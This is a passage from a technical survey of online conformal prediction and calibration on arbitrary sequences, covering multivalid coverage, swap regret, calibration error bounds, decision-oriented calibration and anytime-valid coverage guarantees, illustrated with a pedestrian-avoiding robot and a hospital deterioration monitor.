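One method computes a threshold for each sufficiently large group and gives each new case the highest threshold among the groups that contain it. For example, a child in the rain would get the larger of the thresholds for children and for rain. This guarantees at least 90% coverage in each group, but coverage can be well above 90%, in which case the regions are larger than necessary.

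### Groups and thresholds on arbitrary sequences

All of these results require exchangeable data. On an arbitrary sequence, coverage is a count over the steps that occurred, and researchers have studied three ways of dividing up this count:

- **Group coverage** requires that, for each group on a list, the share of covered steps among those in the group tends to 1 − α. The groups may overlap.
- **Threshold-calibrated coverage** requires the same for each value of the threshold. Of the steps on which the robot used an 18 mm threshold, 90% must be covered, and likewise for 40 mm.
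- **Multivalid coverage** combines the two and requires 90% coverage for each pair of a group and a threshold, such as the rainy steps with a threshold of 40 mm.

The coin method can satisfy group coverage, because its coverage tends to 90% in every group that keeps recurring. Threshold calibration rules it out, because the coin method's full sets always contain the outcome and its empty sets never do.

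Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, introduced a fast algorithm for multivalid coverage, called MVP. It assumes scores between 0 and 1 and divides this range into m equal buckets. For each pair of a group and a bucket, it records the number of steps n and the excess coverage V, which is the number of covered steps minus (1 − α)n. When a new case arrives, MVP does the following:

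1. For each bucket, it adds up a balance over all groups that contain the case. Each group contributes (e^(ηV/f) − e^(−ηV/f))/f, where η is a small constant and f is roughly √n. The balance is positive if coverage in that bucket has been too high for these groups and negative if it has been too low.
2. If all balances are positive, it sets the threshold to 0. If all are negative, it sets the threshold to 1.
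3. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring buckets whose balances have opposite signs. It chooses at random between a threshold exactly on their boundary and one a tiny distance below it.

The random choice in the third step barely affects the prediction set, but it determines which bucket's record includes the outcome. Suppose that, for a child in the rain, the balance is −3 for thresholds between 20 and 30 mm and +1 for those between 30 and 40 mm. MVP picks a threshold just under 30 mm with probability 1/4 and exactly 30 mm with probability 3/4, so the average balance is ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 1 = 0. A covered outcome moves the balance toward zero if it is recorded in the first bucket and away from zero if it is recorded in the second. A miss does the reverse. On average the two effects cancel to first order, whatever the distribution of the next score, so the total imbalance can grow only slowly.

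This argument works only if the two thresholds have almost the same coverage probability. Bastani and colleagues therefore assume that scores are unlikely to fall in any given very short range, which the user can ensure by adding a little noise to the scores. If every score were exactly 30 mm, for example, the assumption would fail, and any threshold would cover either every outcome or none.

The expected coverage error for a pair that has occurred n times shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate, because even sets with exactly the right coverage probability would deviate by about as much through chance. But the bound's constant factor exceeds 65 for 20 groups and ten buckets, so a single pair needs more than 420,000 steps, or about 12 hours of the robot's time, before the bound falls below 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues believe that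 this heavy dependence on the number of groups comes from their proof, not the algorithm.

They tested MVP on 20 years of stock returns. They divided the trading days into 20 overlapping groups, those whose numbers are multiples of 1, 2 and so on up to 20, and added different amounts of noise to the groups. MVP had the right coverage in every group, but adaptive conformal inference did not. They also presented the data in increasing order of score, so that the scores grew much like the errors outside the school. Adaptive conformal inference then issued the largest possible interval on most days, while MVP's thresholds rose with the scores.

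### Swap regret

Low regret does not guarantee coverage on arbitrary sequences, as an earlier example showed. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that it does if the scores are independent draws from one reasonably smooth distribution and the thresholds do not depend on the features. But group coverage requires thresholds that depend on the features, and the guarantee then fails even for independent data. Suppose that half of all pedestrians, chosen at random, are type A with a score of 0.5, and the rest are type B with a score of 1. Thresholds of 0.4 for type A and 0.9 for type B have negative regret but never cover.

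Swap regret uses a stronger comparator than one fixed threshold for all steps. It allows a rule that replaces each threshold value with another wherever it occurred. In the example, with a 50% target, each threshold is 0.1 too low and has a pinball loss of 0.05, and ordinary regret is −0.075 per step. But replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 and every 0.9 with 1 removes the loss, so swap regret is 0.05 per step and its total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

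Ramalingam and colleagues show that low swap regret is equivalent to threshold-calibrated coverage if the scores at each threshold value are neither too concentrated nor too sparse. If swap regret is low, then on all the steps with a threshold of, for example, 18 mm, no other fixed threshold would have had a much lower loss. The pinball loss is lowest at the 90% quantile of the scores on those steps, so 18 mm must be close to that quantile, and about 90% of the steps must be covered. If total swap regret is γ and a threshold occurs on n steps, its coverage error is of order √(γ/n), apart from a small term that depends on how finely the thresholds are spaced.

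The same argument applies within each group, so low swap regret in every group is equivalent to multivalid coverage. Existing algorithms for swap regret therefore produce prediction sets with multivalid coverage.

### A separate adjustment for each group

Ramalingam and colleagues also propose a simpler algorithm for group coverage without threshold calibration. It extends the adaptive threshold update to many groups by storing one number θ_i for each group i. The threshold for a new case is the sum of θ_i over all groups that contain it. After a miss, each θ_i in that sum rises by η(1 − α), and after a covered outcome, each falls by ηα.

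Suppose the robot uses three groups, with θ = 15 mm for all steps, 12 mm for rain and 8 mm for children. An adult in dry weather gets a threshold of 15 mm, and a child in the rain gets 35 mm. If the region for the child misses and the step size is 10 mm, all three values of θ rise by 9 mm. The next child in the rain then gets a threshold of 62 mm, and even an adult in dry weather gets 24 mm.

If every number starts at zero, adding up the updates for group i gives

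(misses in group i) − α × (steps in group i) = θ_i/η

where θ_i is the value after the last step. This is the same identity as for the basic method, so coverage in a group tends to 90% if θ_i grows more slowly than the number of steps in the group.

The difficulty is to bound θ_i. With one group, a threshold above the largest score always covers, so the updates bring θ_i back down. With several groups, the same argument limits only the sum of the θ_i, so one could keep rising while another falls. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that no θ_i can exceed the order of √T after T steps. For scores between 0 and 1, a step size of 1 and k groups, the coverage error in a group with T_i steps is then at most of order √(kT)/T_i.

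This guarantee is weak for the robot. With three groups, a step size of 10 mm and rain on 5% of steps, the full bound allows more excess misses in the first hour than there are rainy steps. The excess miss rate it allows falls below 10 percentage points only after about 200 hours. Separate thresholds for rain and dry weather did much better, but they work only for groups that don't overlap. If membership in a group can be partial, the √T bound on θ_i cannot be improved. Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that a much better bound holds when each case is either fully in a group or outside it.

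They compared this algorithm with MVP on three datasets, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Data | Number of cases | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of AMD's share price | 5,283 | 20, by day number |
| Noise from aircraft wing sections | 1,503 | 6, by position in the sequence |
| Incomes in California, then Pennsylvania | 52,794 | 12, by race and sex, including one for everybody |

Group coverage converged much faster with the new algorithm than with MVP on all three, and MVP did not fully converge for some of the smaller groups. The values of θ_i stayed below a small constant throughout, which supports the conjecture.

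However, the comparison measured coverage but not the size of the sets. The main runs used a step size of 1, so a single miss raised the threshold by at least 0.9 on a scale where no score exceeds 1. Corrections this large bring the miss rate to its target quickly but can make the sets alternate between very large and very small. MVP is also designed to meet a harder requirement, which is the right coverage at each threshold as well.

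In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos and colleagues independently derived the same kind of group guarantee from a more general condition. A sequence of parameter vectors is in gradient equilibrium if the average gradient of the losses tends to zero. For the pinball loss with one parameter per group, each component of the average gradient is one group's coverage error multiplied by that group's share of the steps. With a constant step size, the identity above implies that equilibrium holds exactly when the parameters grow more slowly than T.

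This account also explains the √T. With one parameter, the updates point back towards zero whenever the parameter is too large, so it stays bounded. With two or more, an update can be at right angles to the parameter vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the vector's squared length then grows by a constant amount per step, so its length grows like √T. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average gradient shrinks like 1/T with one parameter but, in the worst case, only like 1/√T with two or more. If the updates always have a sufficiently strong inward component, the average gradient again shrinks like 1/T.

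Other losses give other guarantees. With squared error, for instance, each group's average prediction approaches its average outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this to correct predictions of how long patients would stay in a Boston hospital system, separately by ethnicity and by marital status.

### Smooth neighbourhoods in place of groups

Groups have sharp boundaries, so nearly identical cases can be treated differently. A group of everyone within two metres includes a person at 1.99 m but not a person at 2.01 m. A more flexible requirement is that coverage errors average zero after each is multiplied by a weight that depends on the case's features. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this requirement among the partial ways around the impossibility theorem. Weights of 1 inside a group and 0 outside give ordinary group coverage, but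 weights can also decrease gradually with distance.

In *Localized Adaptive Risk Control* (2024), Zecchin and Simeone apply this idea online. Their threshold is the sum of an offset shared by all cases and a function of the features. The offset follows the usual update. After a miss, the method adds a bump to the function, centred on the current features, and after a covered outcome it subtracts a smaller one. Older bumps gradually shrink. If the robot's region misses a fast pedestrian in light rain, later regions grow most for other fast pedestrians in similar weather. The method also works for losses other than misses, such as the share of a tumour that a predicted outline leaves out.

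Zecchin and Simeone prove two guarantees. For independent data from one distribution, the weighted miss rate of the time-averaged threshold function ends up at most slightly above the target α, and the possible excess grows as the weights become more local. On an arbitrary sequence, the overall miss rate differs from the target by at most κ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T, where κ is the maximum height of a bump before scaling by the step size. Their experiments used κ = 1, which makes the second guarantee uninformative because a miss rate is always within 1 of its target. A κ of 0.01 would guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target in the long run, but the threshold would then hardly vary with the features.

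In practice, overall coverage stayed close to its target. On 45,312 electricity demand readings from New South Wales, both the localised and ordinary methods converged to 90% coverage. The ordinary method missed more often at weekends, and this gap shrank as the localised method's bumps became narrower. A second test involved outlining tumours in images from five sources. The ordinary method met its overall target but left out far more of the tumours from one source, while the localised method's results were more even across sources.

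The localised method must store the features of every past case, because each case has its own bump. After an hour, the robot would have to add up 36,000 bumps ten times a second. Zecchin and Simeone offer a version that limits memory but loses some local accuracy.

### Unnamed and rare groups

Each of these methods guarantees coverage only for groups or neighbourhoods that the engineers choose beforehand. The robot must also be able to tell whether a case belongs to a group before the outcome is known. It can have a group for children near a road, but not one for children who are about to run into it. A guarantee cannot extend to groups defined after the outcomes are known, because the steps where the predictions missed always form a group with zero coverage. Even for a chosen group, such as cases in rain, a long-run guarantee allows all the misses to occur in the first minutes of each storm.

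Vovk advises keeping a typical category above about 100 cases, which is easy for rain but not for rare groups, such as situations that arise a few times a day. If a group with its own threshold comes up on ten steps a day, the limit of 101 excess misses allows the robot to miss on every one of those steps for 11 days.

The engineers can rule this out by starting the group's threshold at one metre, the largest possible error. The number of misses in the group can then exceed the target by at most one. But with a step size of 10 mm, each covered outcome lowers the threshold by only 1 mm. If the right threshold is 60 mm, reaching it takes 940 covered steps, and for the first three months the robot will brake for people who are well clear of its path.

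## Calibrated probabilities on arbitrary sequences

A robot can use a prediction set as a region to avoid, but prediction sets are less useful for the many warning systems that predict a yes or a no. For example, a hospital monitor might assess every hour whether a patient will deteriorate within the next hour. A prediction set for this outcome can contain only "yes", "no", both or neither. To cover the outcome with 90% probability, the set must contain both answers for a patient with a 15% chance of deteriorating and for one with an 85% chance. These patients need very different care, and a probability forecast distinguishes between them.

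Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p occur a share p of the time. To measure this on a sequence, let n(p) be the number of steps with forecast p, and m(p) the number of those steps on which the event occurred. The total calibration error is

Σ |m(p) − p × n(p)|

where the sum runs over all forecast values used. Suppose the monitor issues ten forecasts:

| Forecast | Steps | Deteriorations expected | Deteriorations observed | Error |
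|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The total error is 1.4, or 0.14 per step. Over all ten steps, the forecasts add up to 4.4 deteriorations and 5 occurred, a difference of 0.6. The total error is larger because errors at different forecast values cannot cancel.

### Why a deterministic forecaster can always fail

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a consistent Bayesian forecaster is certain, by the forecaster's own prior, to be calibrated in the long run. Dawid doubted that any such forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, confirmed the doubt in a single page. Nature works out the forecast x and makes it rain with probability

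f(x) = x + 1/2 if x ≤ 1/2, and 1 − x if x > 1/2

Since f(x) never equals x, the share of rainy days among those given any recurring forecast tends to a value different from that forecast. Dawid reached the same conclusion in the same year.

The adversary can cause even more error with a simpler strategy, making the event happen whenever the forecast is 1/2 or less and preventing it otherwise. Every outcome then differs from its forecast by at least 1/2. Errors at the same forecast value all have the same sign and cannot cancel, so the total error after T steps is at least T/2. A better model does not prevent this, because the adversary can calculate any forecast that a fixed rule produces from past data.

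### How randomising helps

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated on every sequence. Journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true, and it was published seven years after the technical report.

The adversary in this result may know the forecaster's algorithm, all past forecasts and outcomes, and the probabilities with which the forecaster will draw its next forecast from several values. But it must fix the outcome before it sees the draw. On a hospital ward, this condition fails if staff see the forecast and give a treatment that changes the outcome.

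Suppose that the monitor has recorded at least one deterioration too few at forecast 0.4 and at least one too many at 0.5. It tosses a fair coin to choose between the two values. If the patient deteriorates, the total error falls by 0.6 if the coin chose 0.4 and rises by 0.5 if it chose 0.5. If the patient stays well, the total error rises by 0.4 if the coin chose 0.4 and falls by 0.5 if it chose 0.5. The expected total error therefore falls by 0.05 whatever the adversary does, but an adversary who saw the coin could make the error rise every time. MVP, the algorithm for coverage within groups, randomises between neighbouring thresholds for the same reason. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* shows that randomising between two adjacent values is always enough, so the method only needs to hide which of the two it chose.

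*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a suitable randomised strategy exists. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, and so can calculate the true probability of the event at each step and round it to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N) per step. Chance adds a second error, because over n steps with the same forecast, the number of events differs from its expected value by at most about √n/2 on average. Over T steps and all N forecast values, these differences add up to at most √(NT)/2. That is ½√(N/T) per step, which equals 1/(2N) when T = N³, so the expected total error is then at most 1/N per step.

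The real forecaster does not know the adversary's strategy. But with a fixed number of steps and a finite list of forecasts, the two play a finite game, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the adversary's strategies, a single randomised strategy is equally good against all of them. This proof does not construct the strategy, but other proofs do.

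A ward with 20 patients makes 480 hourly forecasts a day. If the outcomes arrived one at a time, Hart's bound would guarantee an error of at most 0.05 per step after 8,000 forecasts (17 days) and 0.01 after a million (nearly six years). A bound of 0.05 is too weak to be useful for rare events, because if patients deteriorate in 2% of hours, a monitor that always forecasts zero has an error of only 0.02.

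### How fast the total error must grow

Hart's bound of 1/N per step after N³ steps gives a total error of order T^(2/3) over T steps. A lower bound of order √T follows from the case where outcomes are fair coin tosses, since even a forecaster who always gives the correct probability of 0.5 accumulates a chance deviation of that size.

The true rate is hard to find because false forecasts can reduce calibration error. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, describe a sequence of coin tosses followed by a long run of ones and a long run of zeros. If too few ones appear while the forecaster predicts 0.5 for the coin tosses, it can keep predicting 0.5 during the run of ones, even though those outcomes are known in advance, until half of the outcomes forecast at 0.5 are ones. On a hospital ward, this would mean forecasting a 50% risk for patients who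 are sure to deteriorate, to offset the calibration error from earlier forecasts.

Qiao and Valiant constructed an adversary that prevents many of these repairs. If there have been too many ones at a forecast of 0.5, the adversary makes ones more likely, so repeating 0.5 increases the error. This forces a total error of order T^0.528. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues raised the exponent to 0.54389 in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), using an adversary that does not react to past forecasts. They also proved that some forecaster improves on T^(2/3), but did not calculate by how much.

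Two 2026 papers extend this work. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an algorithm that achieves an error bound below T^(2/3) in a practical amount of time. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtain the first explicit exponent below 2/3. The table shows the values the bounds would take for a million forecasts if all constants were 1.

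| Bound | Exponent of T | Total error at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, Foster and Vohra | 0.6667 | 10,000 |
| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | 0.6629 | 9,500 |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | 0.5439 | 1,800 |
| Lower, Qiao and Valiant | 0.528 | 1,500 |
| Lower, coin tosses | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is still wide, and the improvement in the upper bound matters more for theory than for hospital practice. Stronger requirements make the problem harder. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that when forecasts must be calibrated within groups of cases, the error cannot in general grow more slowly than T^(2/3). Forecasts over many possible outcomes, such as a long list of complications, are even harder to calibrate. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites results showing that the number of steps needed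 for an error of ε can then grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

### What calibration is worth to someone who acts

Suppose an hour of a nurse's time at a patient's bedside is worth 3 units, and a deterioration with no nurse present does 10 units of harm. The nurse prevents the harm but does not affect whether the patient deteriorates. If the probability of deterioration is p, going without a nurse does 10p units of harm on average. The ward should therefore send one if p exceeds 3/10, the value of the nurse's hour divided by the harm.

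If the forecasts are calibrated, this rule's average cost on the actual record equals the cost computed from the forecasts. Among the steps with forecast 0.4, 40% end in deterioration, so a nurse costs 3 per step and doing without one would have cost an average of 4. Among those with forecast 0.1, doing without one costs an average of 1. The ward has chosen the lower-cost action at every forecast value, so it could not have reduced its total cost by replacing one action with the other wherever it occurred, which means it has no swap regret. The same argument works for any costs and any number of actions. Conversely, if acting on the forecasts leaves no swap regret in any decision problem, the forecasts must be calibrated.

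The ten forecasts in the first table were not calibrated. On the five steps with forecast 0.2, the ward sent no nurse, and two deteriorations did 20 units of harm. Sending a nurse on all five steps would have reduced the loss to 15 units, so the ward had a swap regret of 5 units. At the other two forecast values, sending a nurse was the right choice.

The same forecasting error does not harm a ward where a nurse costs 1 unit, because that ward sends one even at a forecast of 0.2. A ward where a nurse costs 4.5 units is also unaffected, because it should not send one even at the true rate of 0.4. Miscalibration does harm only when the ratio of cost to loss lies between the forecast and the true rate.

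### Faster guarantees for decisions

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn this observation into a measure called calibration decision loss. For a given decision problem, they calculate how much the average payoff would rise if every forecast were replaced by the frequency observed when that forecast was made. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

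The decision loss can be far smaller than the calibration error. Suppose a monitor uses 100 forecast values equally often and each is 0.01 too low, so the calibration error is 0.01 per step. A ward with a single threshold can be misled at only one of the 100 values. It loses at most 0.01 per step on average when that value is forecast, and so at most 0.0001 per step overall. Hu and Wu show that, in general, the decision loss lies between the square of the calibration error per step and twice that error.

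They also give an efficient randomised algorithm whose expected decision loss per step is of order log T/√T. This is a faster rate than any algorithm can achieve for calibration error. No algorithm can beat order 1/√T on coin tosses, so only the logarithm could be improved. The bound holds for every user at once, whatever their loss function and however many actions they have. The logarithm matters in practice, because with all constants set to 1, the new bound falls below the classical T^(−1/3) only after more than 20 million steps.

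*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) studies decision calibration, a weaker requirement than full calibration, for users with a limited number of actions. If the ward's threshold of 0.3 is known in advance, the average forecast only has to match the frequency of deterioration on the steps where the ward sends a nurse and, separately, on the steps where it doesn't. All forecasts on the first set of steps exceed 0.3, so their average does too, and so does the actual frequency. Sending a nurse therefore led to a lower total loss on those steps than not sending one, and the same reasoning supports not sending one on the rest.

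*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that, given only decision calibration, acting as if the forecast were exact has the best guaranteed average payoff of any decision rule based on the forecast. A more cautious threshold therefore cannot improve the ward's worst case, even if the ward suspects that the forecasts are wrong in some way these checks miss.

Some weaker calibration measures give no guarantee about decisions. Smooth calibration error combines the errors at neighbouring forecast values, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists a total error of order √T as achievable. Suppose the forecasts alternate between 0.499 and 0.501, and the patient always deteriorates after the lower forecast and never after the higher one. The smooth error is almost zero because the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5,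 but a ward with a decision threshold of 0.5 makes the wrong choice every hour.

### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and not help a ward decide which patients need a nurse. Suppose patients deteriorate in 10% of hours and monitor A always forecasts 0.1. Monitor B forecasts 0.4 in a fifth of the hours and 0.025 in the rest, and is also calibrated. With the costs above, the ward never sends a nurse if it uses monitor A, so deteriorations do 100 units of harm per 100 hours. With monitor B, it spends 60 units on nurses and suffers 20 units of harm, a total of 80. The ward has no swap regret with either monitor, because swap regret compares its decisions only with others based on the same forecasts.

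This happens with real algorithms too. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) ran a randomised forecaster with a calibration guarantee on five years of rain data from Pittsburgh. Its only input was past rain. After about 2,000 forecasts it settled on a 0.35 probability of rain and never changed it, while the frequency of rain in the data was about 0.37.

A cleverer test of the forecasts would not solve the problem either. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a result after a fixed number of steps and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, someone who knows nothing about the weather can find a randomised strategy that nearly always passes too.

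Forecasts can still be compared by their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and q, how often the event occurred when that forecast was given. The refinement part is the average of q(1 − q), which is low when the forecasts separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones, a property known as sharpness. The calibration part is zero for both monitors, but refinement is 0.09 for monitor A and 0.0675 for monitor B. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that forecasters should be judged by the Brier score because anyone can make the calibration part small.

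### Recalibrating a model as outcomes arrive

In practice, a hospital would start from a model that uses the patient's data and correct its probabilities. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b. If the model's probability is f, the corrected probability p satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a × ln(f/(1 − f)) + b

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, overconfident forecasts of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. A positive b raises all the probabilities, and a negative a reverses their order.

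Engineers usually fit Platt scaling's parameters a and b once, on a fixed set of past cases. Gupta and Ramdas's online Platt scaling updates them after every outcome. They judge it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. On any sequence of T outcomes, its total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed a and b by at most an amount of order log T. But even the best fixed pair may be badly calibrated, so this bound does not guarantee calibration.

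They therefore add a second stage based on Foster and Hart's "calibeating", which improves another forecaster's predictions by using them only to sort cases. It puts the corrected probabilities into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and then makes a new forecast within each bin in one of two ways:

- **Tracking** forecasts the frequency of the event in that bin so far. If 85% of past patients in the 0.7 to 0.8 bin deteriorated, the next one gets 0.85.
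- **Hedging** runs a separate randomised forecaster in each bin, which guarantees calibration on arbitrary sequences.

For bins of width ε, the expected calibration error per step with hedging is at most ε/2 + 2/(ε√T). With ten bins, this bound is 0.25 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.10 after 160,000. The ward would need eleven months to make 160,000 forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas note that Kuleshov and Ermon had combined binning and hedging in 2017, on top of an arbitrary forecaster.

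They tested the methods on four public datasets: bank marketing, credit default, customer churn and fetal health. To create drift, they sorted each dataset by one feature, such as the customer's age, with some noise added. They trained a random forest on the earliest cases and recalibrated it on later ones. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the unmodified model or a single fit of a and b, and tracking reduced the error further on all four datasets. Tracking also did best when they shuffled the data. The loss of sharpness was mostly below 0.005 but larger on the fetal health data.

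On these datasets, refitting a and b every few hundred steps worked almost as well as updating them continuously. It did much worse only in simulations with stronger drift. Tracking, the best method in the experiments, also has no proven limit on its calibration error. Its forecast is the average outcome over all past cases in the bin, so after 1,000 cases a new outcome moves it by at most 0.001. If the outcome rate in a bin changes late in the sequence, tracking will adapt as slowly as a threshold with decaying steps.

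Hedging guarantees calibration, but it can make the original forecasts less accurate. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, show that an algorithm can bring the calibration error per step down to ε, while raising the average squared loss by at most ε², in on the order of 1/ε³ steps. The best earlier method needed 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.05 and constants of 1, that is 8,000 steps instead of 160,000. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order 1/ε³, so preserving the accuracy of an existing model is strictly harder than calibration alone.

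## Keeping misses within a limit at every moment

Most guarantees for calibration and long-run coverage describe an average after a number of steps fixed in advance. But engineers testing a robot usually check the record every evening and use it to decide whether to continue the trial, change the robot or report to the city. Because the time at which they act depends on the data, a guarantee for a fixed time does not apply to it.

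Suppose the engineers collect calibration errors one at a time and stop as soon as the estimated threshold falls below 17 mm. If the errors are exponential with a mean of 8 mm, 90% coverage requires a threshold of about 18 mm. The estimate moves up and down as errors arrive, so the engineers stop when it happens to be low. For any fixed number of errors, the threshold covers the next outcome with an average probability of at least 90%, but the threshold they keep covers it with a probability of at most 88%.

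*Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves that 90% coverage holds for every way of choosing the moment only if the lowest coverage over all moments is at least 90% on average, since the choice might always fall on the worst moment. In its simulation of 100 streams of 100,000 independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest coverage in a stream averaged 83.8% under ordinary split conformal prediction with a 90% target.

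### Misses and their probabilities

The robot's log records whether each region missed, but not the probability ν_t of a miss, which nobody observes. If a region with a 50% chance of missing happens to cover, the log records a success. After an hour, the log might by chance contain 3,600 misses even though the probabilities add up to 3,700.

A company that pays for each miss cares how many occurred, while an engineer who wants to know how reliable the regions were, apart from luck, cares about the probabilities of a miss. Adaptive conformal inference limits only the number of misses, which exceeds the target by at most 21 at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Limiting the sum of the probabilities as well requires a bound on the gap between that sum and the number of misses that holds at all times simultaneously.

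### Betting against the robot

Imagine a sceptic who suspects that the robot misses more than 10% of the time. The sceptic starts with €1 and, before each step, stakes a fifth of the current money on a miss at odds of nine to one. A miss multiplies the money by 2.8 and a covered outcome multiplies it by 0.8. If the probability of a miss is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

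so the game is fair. If the probability is lower, the sceptic loses money on average. A quantity whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value is a martingale. If the expected next value is never higher than the present one, the quantity is a supermartingale.

By Ville's inequality, if the sceptic's money is a supermartingale that starts at €1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches €1/δ is at most δ. To see why for δ = 5%, suppose the sceptic stops playing on reaching €20. Stopping cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the average final amount is at most €1. If the probability of reaching €20 were above 5%, the average would be above €1. The bound covers the whole run, however long it lasts, whereas Markov's inequality gives the same 5% only for one moment fixed in advance.

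If the robot actually misses 25% of the time, the sceptic's money grows by about 9% per step and typically reaches €20 after about 33 steps. Reaching €20 is strong evidence against the 10% claim, even if the sceptic chose when to stop.

A confidence sequence turns such bets into an estimate. If the probability of a miss is constant, we can run a separate bet against each possible value and discard a value once the bet against it reaches 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value is never discarded. If the probability changes from step to step, a bet on the sum still works. For any fixed λ > 0, the quantity

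exp(λ × (sum of ν_t − number of misses) − λ²T/8)

is a supermartingale, whatever the probabilities are. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step T:

sum of ν_t ≤ number of misses + ln(1/δ)/λ + λT/8

For δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.026, the margin is 232 misses after an hour. After 36 seconds it is already 116, although a λ chosen for that moment would give 23. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a remedy called stitching, which divides time into periods that double in length, uses a different λ in each, and splits the error probability δ among them. The margin then grows like √(T log log T), only slightly faster than the √T growth when λ is chosen for a single moment.

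### Coverage that holds while calibration data accumulate

If the data are independent draws from one distribution, a somewhat higher threshold is enough to protect engineers who stop early. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla let the user spread an error budget over time. Moments with a larger share of the budget need a smaller margin, so engineers who expect to stop after about 1,000 errors can put most of the budget around that point. In the simulation with normal data, the lowest coverage of these sets averaged 89.0%, well above 83.8% but slightly below the 90% in the theorem.

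Hultberg and colleagues guarantee coverage for nearly every stream rather than on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss probability is at most α for every size of the calibration set. Their threshold is the smallest one that misses no more than a fraction α − γ_n of the n calibration cases, where γ_n is a safety margin.

With α = δ = 0.1, the robot's region is infinite until there are 53 errors. With 1,000 errors, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for a guarantee that holds only at that sample size. If the errors are exponential, the threshold is about 21.7 mm instead of 20.6 mm, a small increase for being free to stop at any time. The exact 90% quantile is 18.4 mm. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that the margin can hardly shrink faster. If the miss probability changes continuously with the threshold, any fixed margin that vanishes faster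 than √(log log n/n) will fail at some point with probability 1.

Xu and colleagues used betting to obtain this kind of guarantee in 2024. According to Hultberg and colleagues, the method of Xu and colleagues runs a separate bet for each candidate threshold and can also choose which cases to label. Because the thresholds come from the bets rather than a formula, it is harder to tell how quickly the miss probability approaches α.

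Hultberg and colleagues extend their method to cases where conditions change in a known way between calibration and use. Suppose it rained on 5% of steps during calibration but rains on 20% in the city where the robot will work, and that in a given kind of weather, people behave as they did during calibration. Each rainy calibration case then gets a weight of 4 and each dry one 0.84. The guarantee holds for the new city, but the margin is usually larger. The effect of wrong weights is an open question.

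### Alarms for data that stop being exchangeable

The engineers can also use the sceptic's bet to detect that something has changed. Vovk's theorem shows that, as long as the data are exchangeable, the misses of online conformal prediction are independent and each has probability α, so the bet at nine to one is exactly fair. The sceptic's money is called a test martingale, because a large value is evidence against exchangeability. If the robot raises an alarm when the money reaches €20, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

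Outside the school, each error is larger than all earlier ones, so every conformal region misses. The money rises to €2.80, €7.84 and then €21.95, and the alarm sounds after three steps.

The alarm responds much more slowly after a long period without change. During such a period, the sceptic's money typically shrinks by about 9% per step, and after one minute it would take 60 misses in a row to reach €20. The engineers can avoid this by giving the sceptic a new euro before every step. The expected total then grows by at most €1 per step while nothing changes, so with an alarm level of €864,000, a false alarm takes at least 864,000 steps on average. That means at most one false alarm per day of operation on average, and 13 misses in a row always trigger the alarm. But this version no longer limits the probability of a false alarm over the robot's lifetime, and a false alarm becomes almost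 certain if the robot runs long enough.

Both versions bet only on extra misses, so they would not detect that people had become more predictable and the regions needlessly wide, though a bet on too few misses could be added. A more serious problem is that the robot's errors are not exchangeable even under ordinary conditions. The false-alarm bound relies on exchangeability, so it suits a clinic whose patients arrive in no particular order better than a robot on a street. The drift test inside DriftOCP has the same limitation.

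### A limit on the average miss probability

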